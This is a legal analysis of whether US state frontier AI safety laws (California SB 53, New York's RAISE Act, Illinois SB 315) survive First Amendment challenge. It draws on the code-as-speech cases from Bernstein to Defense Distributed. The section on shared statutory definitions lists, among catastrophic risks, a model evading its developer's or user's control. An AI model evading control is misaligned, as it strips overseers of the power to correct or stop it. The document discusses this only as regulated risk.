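# Free Speech, the Right to Compute and Frontier AI Safety Regulation in the United States

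## The safety rules at issue and the tests courts apply

Frontier AI safety regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the severe harms they might cause, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack without human supervision. U.S. state legislatures have been especially active. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute on the subject since September 2025.

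A recurring objection to laws of this type is that they violate the First Amendment, which bars Congress and the states from abridging the freedom of speech. The objection matters because American courts usually review laws that burden speech more strictly than other laws. A judge reviewing a food hygiene rule or a building code asks little more than whether the legislature had a sensible reason for it. If a law burdens speech, the government usually has to defend it with evidence, and it can lose even when the danger is real. How strictly courts review these laws therefore depends largely on whether computer code, a model's weights, a model's outputs or computation itself counts as protected activity, and the answer can differ from one kind of rule to the next.

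### Five regulatory tools

In training, a developer's computers run a model on very large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The working model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the design that fixes how those numbers combine. Outputs are anything the finished model produces in response to an input, including text, images, program code and commands to other software.

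A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, above which a law's duties apply. All three states set it at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that figure, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. In a June paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that such criteria may quickly go out of date and suggested regulating large developers as entities, much as American law already regulates insurers and financial firms.

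Licensing requires a developer to get the government's permission, which an official can refuse, before it trains or releases a model. A registration duty gives officials no such power, so a company can proceed once it has filed its details and paid a fee.

A weight-security mandate requires a developer to protect its model's weights from theft and tampering. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The same concern applies when a developer publishes its weights, so a strict mandate could also forbid posting them online for anyone to download. First Amendment law treats a ban on publication very differently from a requirement to prevent theft, though both are called security.

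Public disclosure rules require a developer to publish information about its models and its safety practices. Legislatures that adopt these rules often also require confidential reports to a state agency.

The last tool is testing and audits. Testers examine the model, for instance by trying to get it to help with a weapon before the public can use it. Auditors check whether the company did what the law, or its own policy, required.

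### What the three states require

California was the first to legislate, on its second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter forerunner of SB 53.

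New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it on December 19, after negotiating an amendment that became law on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest duties by replacing a compute test with a revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Commentary from 2025 therefore describes an earlier version of the act.

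Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the law's annual independent audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The three laws are otherwise very similar, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds one "core regulatory template" in all of them.

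The comparison below follows the statutory texts in AGORA's archived *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
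| Revenue trigger for "large" developers | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Securing weights | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
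| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from January 1, 2028 |
| Filing as a condition of operating | None | Disclosure statement and fee; renewal every two years | Disclosure statement and fee; annual renewal |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the later dates above |

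The laws sort companies into two classes. Frontier developers, meaning any that cross the compute threshold, must publish a short transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers, those that also pass the revenue test, are subject to the safety framework requirement and must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The main penalty clauses also apply only to large developers, so a company that crossed the compute threshold but didn't pass the revenue test would face no fine under those clauses for neglecting its duties.

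All three statutes define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage of more than $1 billion. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statutes exclude risks from information already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (their term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

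The scheme centers on the frameworks, in which a large developer must describe how it handles ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews both before deployment. The statutes leave the substance to the company. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California trusts developers, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it empowers public bodies to check the claims. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois version to federal securities law, under which companies must disclose information and investors judge it for themselves.

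That comparison somewhat understates the obligation. Each statute requires the large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and each makes breaking the framework a punishable violation. A voluntary promise about safety becomes enforceable, though the company can still rewrite it if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The statutes regulate model weights only lightly. The framework must cover the cybersecurity practices that protect *unreleased* weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, but no legislature set a security standard, and no provision stops a developer from publishing weights. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for copying or modification, so a developer that wanted to post its weights online would have to issue a transparency report but could then post them.

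None of the statutes prescribes a safety test or a passing mark. A large developer's transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Illinois audit instead covers the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure provisions. The auditor must get access to unredacted materials and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

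The Illinois Act sets no separate start date for its transparency-report duty, which suggests that the duty begins when the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. But a large developer's report must summarize assessments made under its framework, and the framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028. Law firms disagree about when the reporting duty starts.

None of the three laws requires a licence, and none forbids a release. Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a July survey of state bills, described an earlier RAISE Act that would have barred some risky releases; the 2026 amendment repealed that text and put nothing like the ban in its place. Three provisions come nearer to control over release than the summary answer implies:

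- In New York and Illinois, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and a missing one can cost $1,000 a day. Neither text gives an official the power to refuse a proper filing, which makes this registration. Still, the sentence has the grammar of a licence, and a challenger would quote it.
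- The transparency report is due before deployment or at the same moment. Publication is therefore a condition of lawful release, though nobody in government has to approve what the developer writes.
- A developer whose own framework rules out deploying a model above some level of danger would face a penalty if it deployed one anyway. The state would then be enforcing a limit on release that the company had drafted.

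In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey compares the three laws and argues that lawmakers should begin with mandated transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. That may well be good policy, but disclosure rules require companies to speak, and LawAI, a legal research group, notes that such duties for AI companies are open to challenge under the First Amendment. SpaceXAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, is already before a federal appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling in that case could reach all three frontier statutes. Each of the three has a severability clause, so a court that struck down one provision could leave the others standing.

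### The order of a court's questions

A judge who hears a First Amendment challenge first asks whether the rule covers speech or expressive conduct. If it does, the judge asks whether the rule applies because of what people say. The answers determine the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification the government needs and who has to prove it.

**Speech or expressive conduct.** Books, speeches, films and video games are speech without any test, but courts need one to decide whether conduct is expressive. In May 1970, days after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, Seattle student Harold Spence taped a peace symbol to a US flag and hung it upside down from a window. The state convicted him of improper use of the flag, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Spence v. Washington* (1974). Later courts drew a two-part test from its reasoning.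 Conduct is expressive if the person intends to convey a particular message and the people who see it are, in the circumstances, very likely to understand that message.

Later decisions have both loosened and tightened the Spence test. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about who may march in a Boston parade, the Court wrote that protection cannot depend on a narrow, easily stated message, because that would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it ruled against law schools that wanted to keep military recruiters at a distance to protest the military's policy on gay service members. An observer who saw the recruiters interviewing off campus would not know why unless the school explained, and the Court held that conduct that depends on such an explanation is not inherently expressive. The person claiming protection must first show that the conduct is expressive.

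The First Amendment usually does not apply to a rule that regulates neither speech nor expressive conduct. In the standard example, *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from using a general nuisance law to close a bookstore that customers were using for prostitution. The Court kept an exception for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but inevitably single out people engaged in expression. Three years earlier, it had struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink on similar grounds, because the tax fell almost entirely on newspapers.

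**Content-based or content-neutral.** A law is content-based if it applies because of what is said, and content-neutral if it applies for reasons unrelated to the message. Courts can often tell which it is from the law's text. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town's sign code allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service. The Court held the code content-based even though the town had no ill will toward the church. A law that is neutral on its face can still count as content-based if the legislature adopted it because it disagreed with a message. But a law is not content-based merely because an official has to read something to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court held that a rule was content-neutral even though it distinguished signs advertising things on the premises from signs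 advertising things elsewhere.

**The level of scrutiny.** Three levels matter here, and "heightened scrutiny" covers the stricter two.

Rational-basis review is the default. A law stands if it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and the challenger has to rule out every reason that could support it, including reasons the legislature never mentioned. Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for content-neutral burdens on speech, the government must instead show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for content-based laws, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the law normally fails if a less restrictive rule would work as well. Few laws pass strict scrutiny, but in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates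 personally asking for campaign money.

The sequence has exceptions. Commercial speech has its own form of intermediate scrutiny, the Central Hudson test, and purely factual commercial disclosures can qualify for the more lenient Zauderer review. A legislature can also raise the level of scrutiny by protecting an activity other than speech, as Montana has done for computing. Courts sometimes skip a step. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned, after assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

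**The O'Brien test.** Many safety rules regulate conduct and burden expression only as a side effect. The test for them comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned a draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and Congress had made it a crime to destroy the cards. The Court upheld the conviction and set four conditions, all of which a regulation must meet:

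1. The regulation is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial governmental interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on First Amendment freedoms is no greater than is essential to further that interest.

In O'Brien's case, the government's interest was in a working draft system, which used the cards as proof of registration. That interest would have been the same if O'Brien had burned his card to keep warm. The third condition usually determines which test applies. When Texas prosecuted a protester for burning a flag, its interest in the flag as a symbol arose only because of his message, so in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) the Court applied a much stricter test than O'Brien's and ruled for him. The fourth condition is less strict than it sounds, because courts read "essential" to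 mean that the government would achieve its purpose less effectively without the rule. They do not require the least restrictive rule possible.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints and laws that compel speech. A prior restraint is a rule or order that forbids expression before it happens, including a requirement to get permission first. A law compels speech when it requires someone to say or publish something, such as a public disclosure.

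### A fire code in a theatre

Suppose a city fire code applies to every building that holds more than 300 people. It sets the width of the exits, caps the number of occupants and bans open flames indoors. A theatre company objects to the code on First Amendment grounds.

The rule on exits regulates a theater's doors, not its plays, which are speech. An owner who bricks up an exit probably does not intend to convey a message, and the audience would not see one, so the conduct fails both parts of the Spence test. The code also covers churches, restaurants and sports halls, so it does not single out people engaged in expression. Rational-basis review applies, and the city wins easily.

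Now the director wants an actor to burn a letter on stage. The flame is part of the performance, so the ban reaches expression. The ban is content-neutral because it applies whatever the letter says and whatever the play is about, so the O'Brien test applies. Cities have the power to prevent fires, and the interest is important, since the Iroquois Theatre fire in Chicago killed about 600 people in 1903. The interest is unrelated to the play's message, because a candle in a restaurant poses the same danger. The company can still stage the scene with an electric flame, so the ban probably restricts no more expression than it needs to. A code that prohibited all stage lighting to prevent fires would fail this last step, even though its purpose is good.

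Small changes to the code would change the result. A ban on flames only in plays that mock the mayor would be content-based, and it would fail strict scrutiny because flames are no more dangerous in those plays than in others. A code that applied only to theatres would raise the singling-out problem, though the city could try to justify it by pointing to special features of theatres, such as dark rooms, dense crowds and flammable scenery.

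An inspector who checks a theatre's wiring before opening night is enforcing a safety rule. If the city also requires the inspector to read and approve the script, it has created a prior restraint, even if its concern about fire is sincere. In a similar real case, Chattanooga refused to let the musical *Hair* use its municipal theatre because of what officials had heard about the show, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city in 1975. A required lobby sign that reads "maximum occupancy 400" is compelled speech, but it is factual and hardly anyone would dispute it. The owner would have a much better case against a requirement to post a sign calling the theatre a danger to the public.

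## What the encryption cases decided about computer code

A computer program is harder to classify as speech than a play, because the same text can explain a method to a reader and make a machine carry it out. American courts first faced this problem in three lawsuits in the 1990s over the export of encryption software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Federal agencies wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and drug traffickers, so they required a license to send encryption software abroad.

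The plaintiffs in all three suits wanted to share source code, the text that people write and read in a programming language such as C. A computer cannot run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes.

### Karn: code in a book and code on a disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code for encryption programs printed in its fifth part. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its licensing rules. Karn then asked about a disk that held the same code. The department classified the disk as a "defense article" on the U.S. Munitions List, the catalog of military goods that need an export license, explaining that each program on the disk had its own file, which a user could easily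 compile into a working routine. The State Department (1995) confirmed this decision after a final appeal.

Karn sued, but Judge Charles Richey (1996) upheld the control in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, even while assuming that the source code and its comments were speech. He treated the rule as content-neutral because officials restricted the disk for what it enabled foreigners to do, not for any idea in it. He then applied the O'Brien test and found the restriction narrow enough for its purpose of limiting the spread of encryption products. He called the suit a "classic example" of people turning to the courts needlessly.

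No appeals court ever reviewed that reasoning. While Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court. (The D.C. Circuit is one of the federal appeals courts, or circuits. Most of them cover a region, and their rulings bind the trial courts there, but judges elsewhere don't have to follow them.) Without appellate review, *Karn* is weak authority, but it is an early example of a judge assuming that code was speech and still letting the government restrict it.

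### Bernstein: source code and the licensing official

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that fills fewer than four printed pages. He built it around a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. U.S. export rules covered encryption software but not hash functions. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show that anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption program.

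He wanted to publish the source code, a paper on the method, and English instructions that restated the code. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three. It withdrew its claim over the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 she held first that source code was speech and later that the State Department's licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint. In 1997 she held that the Commerce Department rules that had replaced them were also an invalid prior restraint. The Commerce Department rules exempted printed code but covered the same code on a disk or a website. Karn had lost his case because of that distinction, but Patel found that it "makes little or no sense," according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*.

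A Ninth Circuit panel affirmed her judgment 2–1 in May 1999, on narrower grounds. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) reasoned that people write source code for other people to read as well as for the compiler. Cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. Their colleagues can also test a method by compiling the code and trying to break the encryption.

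One of Bernstein's witnesses, Harold Abelson of MIT, illustrated the point with square roots. The square root of 10 is defined as the number that gives 10 when multiplied by itself, but the definition doesn't explain how to find it. An ancient method is to guess, divide 10 by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat using the average as the new guess. Starting from 3, the first round gives about 3.167 and the second about 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Abelson wrote the procedure as a few lines of code and argued that computer science exists to express this kind of "how to" knowledge.

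The government replied that it was regulating the code's function rather than its expression. Fletcher answered that source code can't control a computer until someone compiles it. More broadly, she objected that the government's argument implied that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" would cancel the protection expression otherwise has. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that nobody would conclude that officials could then license speech.

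She did not extend this reasoning to object code, and she expressly left open in a footnote whether it is protected. Bernstein had not tried to publish any, and the record had no evidence that cryptographers used it to communicate. The Ninth Circuit did not rule that object code is unprotected, although *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a legal analysis of proposals to restrict dangerous AI, reports that it did.

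Much of the opinion in Bernstein's case concerns licensing and would also apply to a license to publish pamphlets. Bernstein had brought a facial challenge, asking the court to strike down the licensing rules in general and not only as applied to him. Supreme Court precedent allowed this if the rules gave an official substantial power to favor some speakers over others and were closely enough connected to expression.

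The Commerce Department decided each application by asking whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests." A test that vague lets an official refuse a critic's application without anyone being able to prove why. Applicants know this and censor themselves. Fletcher cited a National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had good reason not to complain publicly about the process. She contrasted the export rules with building permits, which a city could also misuse against a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. Permit officials only occasionally have power over a publisher, whereas the export office routinely reviewed scientific writing.

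A licensing scheme for speech can be constitutional if it has strict procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three: a short fixed deadline, prompt review by a court, and a rule that the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The encryption rules lacked the first two, so the panel did not need to decide whether they had the third. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application, but that deadline no longer applied if it referred the application to the President. An internal appeal had to be completed only "within a reasonable time," and no court could review the result.

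Because the rules failed as a prior restraint, Fletcher never chose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. She also held that the government's purpose did not matter at this stage, since even a content-neutral licensing rule must limit officials' discretion. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, which might have justified a prior restraint.

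Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but he thought most people who obtained encryption code wanted to use it to encrypt things and would never read it. The rules also covered encryption hardware, which suggested to him that the government was regulating a tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were invalid as applied to his own work, but not for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher, giving her a majority, but wrote separately to agree with Nelson that the First Amendment does not protect code's function of controlling computers.

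### Why Bernstein is weaker authority than its fame suggests

On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the panel ruled, Chief Judge Procter Hug withdrew its opinion by order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). A majority of the circuit's active judges had voted to rehear the case en banc, meaning before a larger group of judges. A withdrawn opinion is not binding, even on trial judges in the Ninth Circuit.

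The en banc court never ruled. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules and let people post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they notified the government. Alan Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the rehearing was withdrawn as moot. Krause's account fits better with later events, because Bernstein went on to challenge the relaxed rules too. The trial court dismissed that suit in 2003 because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement.

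The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, calls the case a landmark that established code as speech. Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, considers this an exaggeration. He argues that *Bernstein* shows only that something can be code and still be speech, which leaves open whether a particular program is speech and whether a particular rule regulates its expressive side. The opinion supports his reading. Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow, and she wrote of software that "much of it surely is not" expressive.

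The part of her opinion on source code lost its authority when the court withdrew the opinion. But the part on licensing applied Supreme Court decisions that are still good law, so a challenger can rely on those decisions directly if the material that needs a license is expression.

### Junger: the encryption ruling that survived

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. He challenged the same Commerce Department rules as Bernstein. The department had told him that he could export his textbook without a license but needed one for his software. The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled for the government in 1998. He reasoned that people overwhelmingly export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas," and that encryption software is no different from a machine built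 to encrypt.

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means" by which programmers can share what they know about programming. The court said that a program's ability to run a machine affects how much regulation the government can justify but does not remove the program from First Amendment protection, and that the right standard is intermediate scrutiny.

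The court never applied that standard. The Commerce Department had relaxed its rules three months earlier, so the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the old or new rules were valid, and the case never returned to them. *Junger* is nevertheless the only appellate ruling from the encryption cases that still stands, and it is broader than *Bernstein*. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to exchange ideas. The Sixth Circuit required only that source code could be used that way, which is true of all source code.

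The law professor Orin Kerr soon objected that this reasoning would apply to everything, because everything is an expressive means of conveying information about itself. In his examples, the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over, and the most instructive way to teach bank robbery is to rob a bank. If conveying information in this way were enough to make something speech, nothing would separate speech from conduct. Kerr's objection suggests that the court should have relied on the facts that Junger was a teacher and wanted students to read his programs, rather than on a property of all source code. Given those facts, the objection does not show that Junger should have lost.

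### Vartuli and Corley: who receives the code

The Second Circuit asked whom the programmer is addressing. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and urged them to follow the signals without using their own judgment. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such markets, said that the company had to register as a trading advisor. The company argued that its product was speech, but the court disagreed because the program used words only to trigger an action. The customer was merely a channel between the signal and the trade, and it did not matter that this channel was a person instead of a semiconductor.

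A year later the same court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Eric Corley published a magazine for hackers, and on its website he posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption protecting films on DVDs. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools for breaking such protection. Corley had posted the program's source code and object code, and argued that the First Amendment protected both.

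The court distinguished three kinds of communication through code:

- **To the computer.** A programmer who gives a machine instructions is communicating in a sense, but the First Amendment never protects it.
- **To the user of the program.** Protection depends on whether the program conveys something that engages the user's mind or will. A brief human action, such as a click to start the program, does not turn its function into speech.
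- **To another programmer.** The First Amendment covers the code because a trained person can learn something from it. The court included object code, which a few experts can read with effort.

Corley's posting belonged in the last group, so he had a First Amendment defense, but the court rejected it and upheld the law. The court found that DeCSS had both expressive and functional parts, and that the statute applied to the program only because it could instruct a computer to decrypt a DVD. The court therefore treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorized access to copyrighted films.

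Courts apply scrutiny to a ban on posting a program because the ban also removes a text that other programmers might want to study. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must justify that loss, but the ban can still stand. Corley had to take the program down even though nobody disputed that programmers could learn from it.

### The 3D-printed gun cases

The company Defense Distributed extended the argument about encryption code to files for making weapons. In 2013 it published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people can make on a 3D printer. The State Department made the company take the files down under the export rules it had applied to Karn's disk. The company sued in Texas in 2015 and asked for an immediate order against the government. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 because it thought the risk to national security outweighed the harm to the company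 while the case continued. It did not decide whether the files were speech. One judge dissented and cited *Corley*. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to Certpool's entry for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*, and the federal government settled with the company in 2018.

New Jersey's attorney general then ordered the company to stop publishing the files to the state's residents, and the legislature made it a crime to distribute them to anyone there who lacks a gun manufacturer's license, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The law covers digital instructions that someone "may use" to program a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part.

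The challenge to that law reached the Third Circuit, which had never decided whether the First Amendment covers code. On February 12, 2026, Krause and two colleagues unanimously ruled against the company. They agreed with the other circuits that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that a court may not assume that it does, because all code is functional and some is only functional. A person who invokes the First Amendment must show that the rule burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas.

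Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score. A score has no purely functional use, she reasoned, whereas writing code can make something happen without expressing anything. If all code were speech, a law against spreading ransomware would need a First Amendment defense. She preferred to compare code with aeronautical charts. Courts have treated a faulty chart as a defective product, like a broken compass, even though it conveys information, but they treated a book about mushrooms as thought and expression. The company had also argued that its files were "information" and that the Supreme Court protects information as such. Krause read the precedents more narrowly, because one involved a recorded conversation about a public issue and the other a law that discriminated against certain marketing messages.

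**What a plaintiff must plead.** A complaint in the Third Circuit now has to identify which of the plaintiff's files the law actually restricts. It also has to give the court enough facts to consider five things:

1. The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
2. How the person who writes or uses the code interacts with it.
3. Who is communicating through the code, and with whom.
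4. Whether the code serves to perform a function, to express an idea, or both.
5. What the code communicates, if anything.

Defense Distributed failed on both counts. Its complaint listed many file types but did not explain which ones could program a printer. Some, such as text files about federal gun laws, plainly could not, and New Jersey's law did not cover them. As for expression, the complaint asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract," which Krause treated as a label rather than a fact. The company had declined the trial court's offer to let it add detail, so the dismissal was final.

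The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech, whether the law is content-based, or whether it would survive any level of scrutiny. The ruling is therefore narrower than some accounts suggest, including the title of Everytown Law's article, *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). Everytown Law is part of a gun-safety group that filed a brief supporting New Jersey. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find the code expressive enough.

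The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong point. In the Sixth Circuit, a program's function affects how strong a justification the government needs, whereas in the Third Circuit it can end the case before the government has to justify anything. The petition adds that the company's files do not run by themselves, since a person needs other software, a printer, materials and some judgment to turn them into a gun.

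The point about timing is serious because a plaintiff who loses at this stage never gets to test the government's evidence. The petition's claim that the Third Circuit broke with a consensus is less convincing. *Corley* had already held that commands to a computer get no protection, and the government had conceded coverage in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit decision that the petition cites as confirming the consensus. The petition also asks about "communicative" code, although the company had failed to explain whether the files communicated anything.

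The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey first waived its right to respond. The Court then requested a response, which usually means that at least one justice wanted to hear more. New Jersey filed its brief on November 25, and the Court has not yet said whether it will take the case. The new test is spreading. Blackman and Flores report that two weeks after Krause's opinion, a federal judge in Florida found it persuasive and refused temporary relief in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* because the complaint lacked the necessary facts.

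### The Tornado Cash rulings

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. The Treasury Department sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. Litigation over Tornado Cash produced rulings on speech, but they came from trial courts.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2023), a federal judge in Texas rejected a First Amendment claim by people who wanted to use Tornado Cash, a sanctioned cryptocurrency mixing service. He reasoned that they could still analyze the code or teach a course about it, and that the sanctions only stopped them from running it to move money. The Fifth Circuit reversed in November 2024 on statutory grounds, holding that programs nobody can alter or control are not "property" that the Treasury can block under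 the sanctions statute. It did not rule on the trial judge's distinction between studying code and running it.

The other ruling came in the prosecution of Roman Storm, one of the service's developers. In September 2024 a New York judge rejected Storm's First Amendment argument for dismissing the charges. Following *Corley*, she did not treat the program's functional capability as speech, and she thought the charges would survive intermediate scrutiny in any case.

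### What the courts agree on and where they differ

The appellate decisions that still stand support a modest rule. The First Amendment covers code when a law burdens someone's use of it to communicate ideas to other people. If the government restricts that code because of what it makes a machine do, the law is content-neutral and courts apply intermediate scrutiny. If nobody is using the code to communicate, the First Amendment does not apply. The Sixth Circuit's decision fits this last part least well, because it treated source code as expressive regardless of its use.

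Suppose, for example, that a state bans programs that unlock the software in tractors. A researcher posts the source code of one on a forum for programmers, and a repair shop sells farmers a compiled version that works at the press of a button.

In the Sixth Circuit, the First Amendment covers the researcher's post without any further showing, and the state has to defend the ban under intermediate scrutiny. The Second Circuit would probably reach the same result because the post is addressed to other programmers. In the Third Circuit, the researcher would first have to plead who reads the code and what they learn from it. That should not be hard for a genuine researcher, but Defense Distributed lost because it left out such details.

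The shop is in a weaker position everywhere. The Second Circuit would probably not treat a button that unlocks a tractor as speech, and the Third Circuit would ask the shop to identify an idea that it conveys to farmers. *Junger* does not settle the question in the Sixth Circuit, because it concerned source code. Object code remains the least settled part of the law. The Second Circuit treats it as speech when programmers use it to communicate with each other, the Ninth Circuit panel left the question open, and the Third Circuit considers whether code is object code as one fact among several. Rozenshtein, Mark and Scher, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, all argue that model weights are functional rather than expressive, partly because people cannot read them as they read source code.

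Which precedents bind a court also depends on where it sits. New York is in the Second Circuit, where *Corley* and *Vartuli* bind the trial courts. California is in the Ninth Circuit, whose *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn and is not binding. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, so a judge there who heard a challenge to SB 315 could choose between the *Junger* and *Defense Distributed* approaches unless the Supreme Court had already settled the question.

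## Whether model weights are expression

The judges who extended the First Amendment to source code reasoned that programmers write it for each other to read. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, because a training program sets them automatically and nobody can read them as text. No court appears to have ruled on whether the First Amendment covers weights. The better-known question of whether it covers AI outputs is also open. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face that question declined to decide it, and the case then settled.

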